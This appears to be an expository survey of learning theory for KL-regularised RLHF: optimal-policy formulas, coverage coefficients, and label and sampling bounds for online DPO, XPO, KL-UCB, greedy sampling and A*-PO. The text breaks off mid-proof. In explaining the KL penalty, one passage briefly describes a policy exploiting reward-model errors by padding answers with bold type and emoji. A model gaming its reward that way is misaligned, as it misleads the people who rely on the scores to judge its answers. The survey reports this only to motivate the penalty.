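# The computational hardness of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty

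## The alignment problem and its two costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that its answers score better with people or an automatic checker. The model produces answers, these are scored, and an optimiser shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that scored well. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, keeps the adjusted model close to the original.

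Scores and computation both cost money. In simplified versions of this process, theorists have shown that a modest number of scores is enough to find a nearly optimal model, but the computation can take too long. Informally, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that if the starting model rarely produces good answers, any learner in their framework must do a lot of sampling. They also proved that, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no method in a large family can both use few scores and run in a reasonable time.

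### Prompts, responses and the KL penalty

The usual formal model is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. Given a prompt x, the language model, called the policy π in this literature, produces a response y with probability π(y|x). The learner then receives a reward r(x,y) between 0 and R_max for that response only. The whole response counts as one action, even if it is a thousand tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time).

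Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, also called the base model. Usually this is a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The aim is to maximise the KL-regularised objective

J_β(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The KL term is the average, over the same draws, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small β lets it move a long way in pursuit of reward.

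The penalty is useful in practice because the reward usually comes from a second model fitted to a limited number of human judgements, and a policy that maximises this learned reward alone may exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type and emoji because the reward model scores them highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, where an unpenalised policy might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In the theorems of Foster and colleagues, the reward is correct apart from random noise, so there are no errors to exploit, but the KL term is still part of the definition of success.

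The same objective covers training on verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and only the source of r changes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points this out, and also points out that widely used algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise surrogates that approximate J_β. A theorem about J_β therefore concerns the target of training, and applying it to a particular piece of training code requires a further argument.

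### The optimal policy in closed form

The objective has an exact maximiser, which one can write down in a line. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. Then

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Now define a normalising constant Z and a candidate policy:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and π*_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the candidate's probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this for r(y) in the objective, and the π_ref terms cancel:

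J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*_β).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π*_β is the unique optimal policy. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π‖π*_β). *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds a training method on this identity.

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore also has zero probability under the optimal policy.

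Take a prompt with three possible responses. Response A is bland and common, with reference probability 0.90 and reward 0. Response B has probability 0.09 and reward 0.5. Response C is excellent and rare, with probability 0.01 and reward 1. The formula gives:

| | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.90 | 0.837 | 0.004 |
| Probability of B | 0.09 | 0.138 | 0.057 |
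| Probability of C | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.939 |
| Expected reward | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.968 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.02 | 4.22 |
| Coverage coefficient | 1 | 2.5 | 94 |

At β = 1 the penalty dominates and the policy barely changes, but at β = 0.1 response C rises from 1% of answers to almost all of them.

The last row of the table gives the coverage coefficient C_cov, which most of the theory depends on. It is the largest ratio π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. In the example, response C has the largest ratio, 0.939/0.01, or about 94. Since rewards are non-negative, Z is at least 1, so C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The true value in the example is far below 22,000 because response C starts with probability 0.01, which can grow at most a hundredfold.

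C_cov is also the average number of draws from the reference policy that rejection sampling needs to produce one sample from π*_β when the rewards are already known. The method draws y from π_ref and keeps it with probability π*_β(y)/(C_cov · π_ref(y)), so it keeps one draw in C_cov on average. At β = 0.1, each sample from the optimal policy takes about 94 reference draws on average.

(The word "coverage" has other uses nearby. Zhao and colleagues define a coefficient that compares errors in the reward estimate on a single response with the average error under the reference policy. For linear rewards and a well-chosen reference policy, its square can be as small as the order of the number of features. It is a different quantity from C_cov.)

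### Linear softmax policies

Without an assumption about how responses relate to each other, a learner would have to try them one by one. This is impossible in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 responses of twenty tokens. The theory therefore needs the assumption that what the learner finds out about one response carries over to others.

Foster and colleagues work with what is perhaps the simplest such assumption. Each prompt and response has a list of d numbers, its feature vector φ(x,y). A linear softmax policy has the form

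π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ,φ(x,y)⟩/β),

where θ is a vector of d adjustable parameters and ⟨θ,φ(x,y)⟩ is the inner product, a weighted sum of the features. Setting θ = 0 gives back the reference policy. This is the closed form of the optimal policy with a linear function standing where the reward stood. So if the reward really is linear, r(x,y) = ⟨θ*,φ(x,y)⟩ for some θ*, the optimal policy is π_θ* and learning comes down to finding d numbers.

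The assumption that the optimal policy belongs to the class is called realisability. It is nearly the same as assuming a linear reward. If π*_β = π_θ*, then comparing the two formulas for a pair of responses y and y′ gives

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)⟩.

Reward differences between answers to the same prompt are linear in the features. The absolute reward level may vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the probabilities, because a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels when Z normalises them.

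The policy π_θ is modeled on a network in which training changes only the last layer. The earlier layers compute fixed features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them and turns it into probabilities. Foster and colleagues also cite some evidence, from work by Malladi and others in 2023, that fine-tuning deep models behaves roughly as if the features were fixed. The match to a real language model is still loose, because a real model applies its last layer at every token, while π_θ reweights complete responses. In general, one cannot rewrite the second kind of policy as the first.

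The simplicity of linear softmax policies makes a lower bound stronger, because a family of methods that fails on them can't have a general guarantee for any broader class that contains them. The positive results may not extend as far, since algorithms with guarantees in the linear case may have none for a transformer, the kind of network that underlies current language models.

### Reward queries and sampling queries

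Learning proceeds as follows. Prompts arrive at random, and for each the learner may pick some responses and ask a reward oracle (a human rater, a proof checker, a test suite) to score them. Each score is a noisy number whose average is r(x,y). The learner may use earlier scores in choosing what to ask about next. In the end it must output a policy π̂ with

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ ε,

and it must manage this with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of responses whose reward the learner asks for is T_data, the count of reward queries. It measures the statistical cost. Foster and colleagues observe that data often constrain training more tightly than computation does, since human labels are expensive and formal verification can be slow.

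T_data doesn't measure the computation needed to choose which responses to submit. Much of the earlier theory left this computation out. Zhao and colleagues assume a "policy improvement oracle" that returns the optimal policy for any reward function, and they suggest rejection sampling as one way to approximate it. This simplification works well for counting labels, but the omitted step can require a lot of computation. Rejection sampling from the reference policy needs C_cov draws for each sample it keeps, and Rafailov and colleagues had already noted that even estimating Z is computationally demanding.

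To measure this work, Foster and colleagues let the learner access the model only through a sampling oracle, which has a weaker and a stronger version.

- With the weak oracle, the learner names a prompt x and receives one response drawn from π_ref, together with its features φ(x,y).
- With the strong oracle, the learner names a prompt x and a parameter θ, and receives one response drawn from π_θ, again with its features.

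T_comp is the number of these sampling queries. The learner sees a response's features only when the oracle produces that response. The weak oracle is a mild assumption, since language models already generate answers by sampling. Assuming the strong oracle is more demanding, because for text π_θ may have no token-by-token form to sample from directly. Foster and colleagues prove their impossibility results even for learners with the strong oracle, while their own algorithms use only the weak one, so the choice of oracle makes each theorem stronger.

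The number of sampling queries stands in for running time because each query takes at least one computational step. An algorithm that must make a million queries must therefore run for at least a million steps. A lower bound on T_comp can also be proved without assuming any unproved conjecture, because the proof depends on the information the learner has received. Theorists have long counted queries this way in optimisation and learning theory.

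The converse fails, because an algorithm can make few sampling queries and still run for a very long time if choosing the next θ requires solving a hard optimisation problem. A small T_comp therefore does not prove that a method is fast. Showing that such a method is slow requires a reduction from a problem already believed to be hard.

One limit of the oracle model is that it does not reveal the log-probability of each response, which someone training a real model can read off. Foster and colleagues discuss this limit and expect lower bounds like theirs to be harder to prove if the oracle did reveal log-probabilities, since these may carry more information than the features.

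The number of reward queries and the number of sampling queries can differ greatly even in a small example. Suppose C is rarer than before, so that responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and let β = 0.05. The optimal policy gives C a probability of about 0.96, and C_cov is about 9,600. If the features are (0,0) for A, (1,0) for B and (0,1) for C, and the labels have no noise, then three labels, one for each response, determine θ* completely. A learner with the weak oracle soon draws A and B, and it can discard further copies without requesting labels because it already knows their features. But it must keep drawing until it sees C, so it makes about 10,000 sampling queries on average and only three reward queries. As C becomes rarer and β correspondingly smaller, the average number of draws grows without limit while the number of labels stays at three.

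With only two parameters here, the learner can use the strong oracle to try a few values of θ until one makes C likely. This shortcut doesn't work with hundreds of parameters, because there are far too many directions to try.

In other methods, the two costs rise together. Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) inverts the closed form. Because β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, DPO can fit the policy directly to the feedback without training a separate reward model. In each round, online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, gets feedback on both, and refits the policy. With numerical rewards and linear softmax policies, each refit is an ordinary least-squares problem, which is easy to solve. Every sample receives a label, so T_comp = T_data. In the example above, this learner would use many labels on repeats of A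 and B because it relies on chance to produce C. In active exploration, the learner instead deliberately seeks informative responses.

### Preferences in place of scores

So far the feedback has been a number, as it is in some datasets. Human labellers for NVIDIA's HelpSteer project score each response on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and mathematical answers often get a 0 or 1. Much of RLHF instead relies on comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses and picks the better one, because these are easier for human annotators (*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, 2025).

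The standard link between picks and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with 73% probability. Comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. The absolute level does not matter here. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

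Converting comparisons into rewards can require many more labels, though, because σ is almost flat for large gaps, with a slope of roughly exp(−gap). Suppose the learner has estimated the probability of a preference to within one percentage point. For two evenly matched responses, this fixes the reward gap to within about 0.04. When the true gap is 5, the same precision leaves an uncertainty of about 1.5. When it is 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and until it first wins, the data look almost the same as they would for a gap of 20. In the worst case, the conversion multiplies the number of labels needed by a factor of the order of exp(R_max). When Foster and colleagues adapt their algorithm to preferences, its guarantee gains this factor but is otherwise unchanged.

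Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, showed that an algorithm can avoid the factor, which researchers had suspected was impossible. If a new response is always compared with one from the weak reference policy, the new response wins nearly every time and the rater's choice carries little information. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the comparison policy with a better one in about R_max stages, so that the comparisons become close enough to be informative. The number of labels it needs grows as d · R_max^7/ε², up to logarithmic factors, assuming that preference probabilities are linear in known features.

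Ignoring constants, R_max^7 is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21, so the improvement is mainly theoretical. The bound also counts only labels, not the time needed to solve the optimisation problem in each round.

The factor exp(R_max) comes from the flat ends of the Bradley–Terry curve and disappears when the feedback is numerical. The ceiling on the coverage coefficient, exp(R_max/β), comes from the distance between the optimal policy and the reference, and it applies to any form of feedback. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 and the ceiling is about 22,000. Foster and colleagues state their hardness theorems for numerical rewards with R_max = 1, so uninformative comparisons cannot explain the hardness.

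### Can both costs be polynomial?

An algorithm's T_data or running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities that describe the problem. These are the number of features d, the inverse accuracy 1/ε and the inverse penalty 1/β, along with the permitted failure probability δ. Theorists usually treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible. The question is whether a single algorithm can keep both T_data and its running time polynomial for linear softmax policies, given that the optimal policy is one of them.

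This question has a strict and a lenient version. In the strict version, the running time may depend only on the quantities just listed, so the algorithm must be efficient even when the reference policy almost never produces a good response. In the lenient version, the running time may also grow polynomially with C_cov, or even with its upper bound exp(R_max/β), but the number of labels must still be small. The answer to the lenient version depends on whether the algorithm requests rewards only on responses sampled from policies in its own class, which is called proper exploration, or may filter and reweight samples first.

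## Sample-complexity theorems: how few reward labels are enough

A learner can find a nearly optimal linear softmax policy with a number of reward labels that is polynomial in d and 1/ε, even if the reference policy almost never produces a good response. To do so, it must deliberately seek out informative responses. Online DPO, which only samples from its current policy, can need exponentially many labels.

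### Online DPO and its lower bound

In each round, online DPO fits θ to the labels so far, samples two responses from π_θ and asks for feedback on both. With numerical rewards, the fit minimises the sum over past pairs of (⟨θ, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)⟩ − (r − r′))². With comparisons, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. Theorists call this passive exploration because no step in either version steers the sampling towards responses that the learner knows little about.

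Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that passive exploration can take exponentially long in 1/β. Their example has two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy such that, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in its first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. That number of rounds is about 6 at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01, and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

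The reference policy in this example gives the better response a tiny probability, so both samples are nearly always the worse response. When the two samples are identical, the log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel and the loss equals log 2 for every policy, so the comparison doesn't affect the fit. The learner gets no useful data until the better response is sampled by chance.

Foster and colleagues restate the result in terms of coverage. For a fixed number of features and a fixed accuracy, online DPO needs at least on the order of min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} reward queries in the worst case. This minimum equals C_cov, because C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β).

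Online DPO can also need far more samples than C_cov. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 and reference probabilities 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and β = 0.05, so C_cov is about 9,600. The learner samples B within a few rounds and correctly learns that it beats A by 0.5. It has no data on C, so a least-squares fit that keeps θ as small as possible gives C the same estimated reward as A. The new policy multiplies B's weight by exp(10), about 22,000, which lowers the probability of C from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 22 million. This policy is about 0.16 short of the optimum. Continuing to sample from the reference policy would have produced C after 10,000 draws on average.

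### XPO and optimism

XPO, the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, changes online DPO in two places. In each round it samples one response from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. It then chooses the next policy by minimising

α Σ log π(ỹ|x) − Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where the sums run over past rounds and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and the rejected response of each pair. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first is an exploration bonus of strength α, which favours policies that give low probability to the responses the reference policy has produced.

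It is not obvious why moving probability away from these responses should help. For a linear softmax policy,

log π_θ(ỹ|x) = log π_ref(ỹ|x) + ⟨θ,φ(x,ỹ)⟩/β − log Z_θ(x),

where Z_θ(x) is the normalising constant. If ⟨θ,φ⟩ were the true reward, β log Z_θ would be the highest achievable value of the objective, by the closed form derived earlier. A low value of log π_θ(ỹ|x) therefore means that θ promises a large improvement over the reference policy's responses. The DPO loss restricts θ to values that fit the labels reasonably well, and among these the bonus picks out the most promising.

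This is a version of optimism in the face of uncertainty, an old principle in reinforcement learning. The learner acts on the most favourable hypothesis that is still compatible with the data. The resulting policy is good if the hypothesis is right, and otherwise it samples the responses whose labels will show that the hypothesis is wrong.

In the example, once the learner has reward labels for A and B, C's parameter can still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Raising it from 0 to 1 increases log Z_θ from 7.7 to 10.8, so the bonus favours 1. The resulting policy produces C with probability 0.96, so the learner will almost certainly get a label for C in the next round. If C were worthless, that label would return its parameter to 0.

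The guarantee assumes that the optimal policy belongs to the class and that no policy in the class has an extreme probability ratio to π_ref. The number of rounds then grows as 1/ε², multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the class and by a quantity called coverability. To find the coverability of a class, choose one distribution μ over responses that makes the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), over all policies in the class and all responses, as small as possible. That ratio is the coverability. In the two-response example it is at most 2, because μ can be uniform, however lopsided the reference policy is. For linear softmax policies and numerical rewards, Foster and colleagues give the bound as

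T_data ≲ d² log(1/δ)/ε²,

with no dependence on C_cov. (With comparisons, XPO's guarantee also carries the Bradley–Terry factor exponential in R_max.)

The proof starts from an exact identity. Write Δ_π(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) for the error in the reward that a policy implies, up to a constant. Since the closed form gives J_β(π*_β) = r(y) − β log(π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)) for every y,

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β E_ref[log π(y) − log π*_β(y)] + E_π[Δ_π(y)] − E_ref[Δ_π(y)],

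where E_ref and E_π average over responses from the reference policy and from π. The bonus controls the first term, because it makes log π small on reference responses. The other two terms measure how badly the implied reward predicts the difference between a fresh response and a reference response. The labels control this error on the responses of earlier policies, and coverability limits how often a new policy can put a lot of weight on responses that all the earlier ones neglected.

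So the label count is settled, but the running time isn't. The DPO loss is convex in θ. The bonus contributes −α log Z_θ, and since log Z_θ is convex, this part of the loss is concave. The sum of the two can have many local minima, and the theorem assumes that the learner finds the global one. Xie and colleagues note that the whole loss becomes convex when β is large compared with R_max, and they expect it to get harder to minimise as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. According to Foster and colleagues, nobody knows how to minimise it in polynomial time for linear softmax policies, even when there are few possible responses. (They also prove, under a complexity assumption, that the difficulty is not special to this loss.)

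### Why the KL penalty allows faster rates

XPO's 1/ε² is the usual rate for learning from noisy rewards. Averaging n labels gives a reward estimate with an error of order 1/√n, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels. Without a KL penalty, a learner that picks the response with the highest estimate loses reward in proportion to this error.

With the penalty, the loss is proportional to the square of the error once the error is small. Suppose that the estimated reward is r + Δ. The learner's policy is then proportional to π*_β · exp(Δ/β), and its shortfall is exactly β times its KL divergence from π*_β. For small Δ this is about

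Var(Δ)/(2β),

where the variance is over responses from the optimal policy. The variance falls as 1/n, so n need only grow as 1/(βε).

For example, suppose a learner swaps the rewards of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose rewards differ by 0.01. Without a penalty, it always chooses the worse response and loses 0.01. With β = 0.1, the penalty keeps both the optimal policy and the learner's policy close to the reference. The optimal policy chooses the better response 52.5% of the time and the learner's policy chooses it 47.5% of the time, so the learner loses only 0.0005.

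Zhao and colleagues proved the first upper bound of order 1/ε for KL-regularised contextual bandits, with a matching lower bound. When β is below 1/4 and ε is below 1/256, any algorithm learning from a class of N reward functions needs at least on the order of min{log N/(βε), log N/ε²} labels in the worst case. The two expressions are equal at ε = β, so the 1/ε rate applies only when the target shortfall ε is smaller than the penalty coefficient β.

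Their own algorithm doesn't explore actively. It samples from the reference policy, fits a reward function, and then samples from the policy this reward function implies. It uses on the order of max{D²/β², 1/(βε)} · log N labels, where D is their coverage coefficient. Coverage appears in a separate term that doesn't depend on ε, instead of multiplying the 1/ε term, but this separate term can be very large. In the example with A, B and C, D² is 10,000 and D²/β² is 4 million.

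*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the coverage term by means of optimism. The algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is, and samples from the policy that would be optimal for these inflated rewards. Its regret, the sum of the shortfalls over T rounds, is of order

(1/β) · d_R · log N · log T.

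Here d_R is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a new response can surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. For linear rewards, d_R and log N are both about d, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall drops below ε after about d²/(βε) rounds. This is fewer than XPO's d²/ε² when ε is below β, and the bound contains neither C_cov nor an exponential in 1/β.

The proof bounds the shortfall in a round by the squared error of the reward estimate, averaged over an intermediate policy between the learner's and the optimal one. The learner has no data from this intermediate policy, so the proof relies on optimism. The bonus makes every error an overestimate, so the squared error, suitably weighted, increases along the path from the optimal policy to the learner's. It is therefore largest under the learner's own policy, which supplies the labels.

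Results from 2026 show that these rates are close to the best possible. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies K unrelated responses to a single prompt. The best achievable regret there is of order K/β, up to logarithmic factors, but changes to √(KT) once β is below √(K/T). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) covers decisions with many steps, for a learner that may try any action in any state. With K state–action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, about KH³/(ε · max{ε, β}) samples are enough, and over a wide range of ε no algorithm can succeed with fewer. The rate again changes at ε ≈ β. In Liu's simulations with H = 40, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n for small samples and as 1/n for large ones, consistent with the theorem.

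The fast rates have two limitations. First, they apply only to the regularised objective. Someone who uses the penalty only to maximise unpenalised reward has to shrink β along with ε, and Liu points out that this brings back the 1/ε² rate. Second, K in the sharp bounds is the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large for a language model.

### Is greedy sampling enough?

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* claims that the KL penalty provides exploration by itself because it keeps every candidate policy random. The algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, fits a preference model, and moves to the policy that would be optimal if the fitted model were right. It uses no exploration bonus, and its regret grows only logarithmically in T, as it does for KL-UCB.

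The argument rests on a simple observation. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some reward function has a probability ratio to π_ref between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). A response that matters to one such policy therefore can't be vanishingly rare under another, and data from one policy tell the learner something about all of them. The cost of the observation is the ratio itself. The main theorems bound the regret by

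exp(1/β) · d_R · log(NT/δ)

up to a constant, and Ji and colleagues quote the same result with the larger factor exp(2/β)/β. At β = 0.1, exp(2/β) is about 485 million. For a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance, the guarantee under the Bradley–Terry model is of order 1/ε, but it carries exp(2/β)/β as well as a coefficient for how well the data cover the reference policy's responses.

The word "efficient" in the title thus refers to growth in T with β held fixed. The paper acknowledges the additional exponential factor, but its simulations can't show the factor's effect because they use six responses and β = 1, where exp(1/β) is only 2.7. In these simulations, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism.

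Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, tightened the analysis. For numerical rewards, they showed that greedy sampling has regret of order

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ),

with no eluder dimension at all. Their proof meets the same intermediate policy as the proof for KL-UCB, but without a bonus the errors can have either sign, and the argument from overestimates fails. They instead compare the intermediate policy with the past policies directly. Any two of these have a probability ratio of at most exp(2/β), which is where the factor comes from. The squared error in round t is then at most about exp(2/β) · log N/t, and adding up 1/t over the rounds gives log T.

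The bound for greedy sampling has exp(2/β) where the bound for KL-UCB has the eluder dimension d_R. Ignoring constants and logarithms, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when β is above 2/log d_R. This threshold is 0.29 for an eluder dimension of 1,000. At β = 0.1, the eluder dimension would have to exceed 485 million for greedy sampling to have the better guarantee. Wang and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that greedy sampling has the sharper bound under strong regularisation and optimism has it under weak regularisation.

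These results are consistent with the lower bound on online DPO, which grows exponentially in 1/β. The upper bounds for greedy sampling also grow exponentially in 1/β, with a larger constant in the exponent. The two-response example should also be hard for greedy sampling in much the same way, because the extra draw from the reference policy is no more likely to be the good response. Some exponential dependence on 1/β therefore seems unavoidable for greedy sampling, even with a better analysis.

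### Optimal advantage regression

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim for problems with right and wrong answers. It states that KL-regularised reinforcement learning "can be solved without any sophisticated exploration" if β is positive and the base model has some minimum chance v_ref of solving each problem. The paper's method, A*-PO, has two stages.

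In the first stage, the learner draws N responses per prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and estimates the best achievable value V*(x) = β log Z(x) from the average of exp(r/β). In the second, it draws one response per prompt from the current policy and uses least squares to fit β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) to r(x,y) − V*(x). By the closed form, the two quantities are equal for every response under the optimal policy. The regression target needs no bonus and no second network to estimate values during training.

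The theorem bounds the shortfall in expected reward, without the KL term. One part of the bound comes from the error in V*, and to bring that part below ε the first stage needs about

N ≈ min{exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v_ref}² · d · log(|X|/δ)/ε⁴

labelled responses for each of the |X| training prompts, if the policies are linear softmax. The minimum in this formula is the coverage coefficient in disguise. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the reference policy solves a prompt with probability p, the largest ratio between the optimal and the reference policy is

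1/(p + (1 − p) · exp(−1/β)).

For β below 1, the largest value of this quantity over the prompts is within a factor of two of min{exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v_ref}, where v_ref is the success rate on the hardest prompt. The first stage's bound grows with the square of C_cov, so a success rate of 5% contributes a factor of 400, and a success rate of 1 in 10,000 a factor of 100 million. The general bound for the second stage is also loose, growing as 1/ε⁸ when the online learner's regret is of the usual order √T.

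A second theorem, for linear softmax policies and plain gradient descent, has a bound that contains 1/λ² instead of v_ref. It assumes that the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, always stay at or above some λ > 0. This is another coverage assumption, and in the example with A, B and C, it makes the bound large. C hardly ever appears under the reference policy, so λ can be at most 0.0001 and 1/λ² is at least 100 million.

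Brantley and colleagues regard the restriction v_ref > 0 as realistic, and they don't expect training to solve problems that the base model never solves in many attempts. In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already solved 62.8% of a set of competition problems reached 76.2% after 11 hours of training with A*-PO. Training with GRPO and PPO took about 20 hours and reached 73.2% and 74.4%, respectively. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, because they used only eight samples per prompt in the first stage and different values of β in the two stages. Dropping every problem that the base model had failed in all eight attempts cut training time by 28% without reducing accuracy.

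The guarantees line up as follows, with logarithmic factors and the size of the policy or reward class left out.

| Method | Labels as a function of ε | Dependence on β and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | lower bound at fixed ε | at least C_cov in the worst case |
| XPO, numerical rewards | 1/ε² | none |
| KL-UCB | 1/ε | 1/β |
| Greedy sampling, first analysis | 1/ε | exp(1/β) or more |
| Greedy sampling, Wang and colleagues | 1/ε | exp(2/β)/β |
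| A*-PO | 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁸ in its two stages | C_cov² in the first stage, 1/β² in the second |

Methods without a bonus use an ordinary regression for each fit, but they need good coverage or a large β. XPO and KL-UCB need neither, but their theorems don't account for all of the computation. The XPO theorem leaves out the minimisation of the non-convex loss. The KL-UCB theorem leaves out two steps: computing the uncertainty of each response, which is itself a hard optimisation problem for a general class of reward functions, and sampling from a policy tilted towards responses that the reference policy may almost never produce. The number of labels needed by SpannerSampling, the algorithm of Foster and colleagues, also doesn't depend on C_cov, but poor coverage increases the number of samples it needs from the reference policy.

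## Query lower bounds: no method can avoid paying for poor coverage

Learning can take a lot of computation even when it needs few reward labels. Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any learner that accesses the model through their sampling oracle must either draw a number of samples that grows with C_cov or request rewards for a fixed fraction of all possible responses.

The theorem concerns a learner that succeeds on every problem with these properties:

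- The parameter θ ranges over the d-dimensional ball of radius 1.
- Feature vectors have length at most 1, and R_max = 1.
- The coverage coefficient is at most some number C*.
- There are at most |Y| possible responses.

Suppose that the learner gets within ε = 1/4 of the optimum with probability at least 3/4. Then either

T_data ≥ |Y|/8, or T_comp ≥ c · min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*},

where c is a fixed constant. The theorem holds even with the strong oracle, which samples from any π_θ, and even if there is only one prompt. Stricter targets can only require more queries.

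For text, the first alternative is infeasible, since an eighth of all twenty-token responses is more than 10^93 labels. The bound on T_comp therefore applies to any realistic learner. That bound includes the term exp(β²d/2) because a learner with few parameters can search the ball for a good θ. When d is at least 1/β³, this term is at least as large as exp(1/(2β)) and drops out of the minimum.

### One hidden response

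The proof uses a problem with a null response, written 0, and a set S of |Y| − 1 other responses. Nature picks one response y* from S at random and, independently, a random direction θ* of length 1. The learner knows neither. The rest of the problem is as follows:

- The reference policy produces y* with probability ε_ref = max{1/C*, exp(−1/(2β))} and otherwise produces the null response.
- The feature vector of y* is θ*, and every other response has the feature vector 0.
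- The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else.

The reward of each response is the inner product of its features with θ*, so realisability holds. The coverage coefficient is at most 1/ε_ref, and hence at most C*. The other members of S have probability zero under every policy in the class. They are included to stop the learner from guessing the name of y* and submitting it directly to the reward oracle.

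Take β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, and let C* be large. Then β²d/2 and 1/(2β) both equal 10, and exp(10) is about 22,000. The reference policy produces y* about once in 22,000 draws, and the theorem requires about 22,000 sampling queries, up to the constant c.

A lower bound of this kind would be uninteresting if the hidden response weren't worth finding. By the closed form, the optimal value is

β log(1 − ε_ref + ε_ref · exp(1/β)) ≥ 1 − β log(1/ε_ref) ≥ 1/2.

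In the example, the optimal policy produces y* with probability 0.99995. Its expected reward is almost 1 and its KL penalty is about 0.5. The reference policy has a value of about 0.00005, so a learner that returns the reference policy unchanged falls short of the optimum by twice the permitted amount.

The same calculation explains the 2 in exp(1/(2β)). If the reference policy gave y* a probability of exp(−c/β), for some c below 1, the optimal value would be about 1 − c. At c = 1 it would be β log 2, or 0.035 in the example, and a learner could ignore y* at almost no cost. So a response that is worth finding can't be quite as rare as the ceiling exp(1/β) on the coverage coefficient would allow. (In their introduction, Foster and colleagues summarise the theorem with exp(R_max/β), but the bound they prove has half that exponent. At β = 0.05 the difference is between 485 million and 22,000.)

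The labeling part of the problem is trivial. Once the oracle has produced y*, the learner can see its feature vector, which is θ*. One noise-free label for y* and one for the null response are then enough to determine the optimal policy.

### Why failed queries teach the learner nothing

When the learner queries the strong oracle at θ, it receives y* with probability

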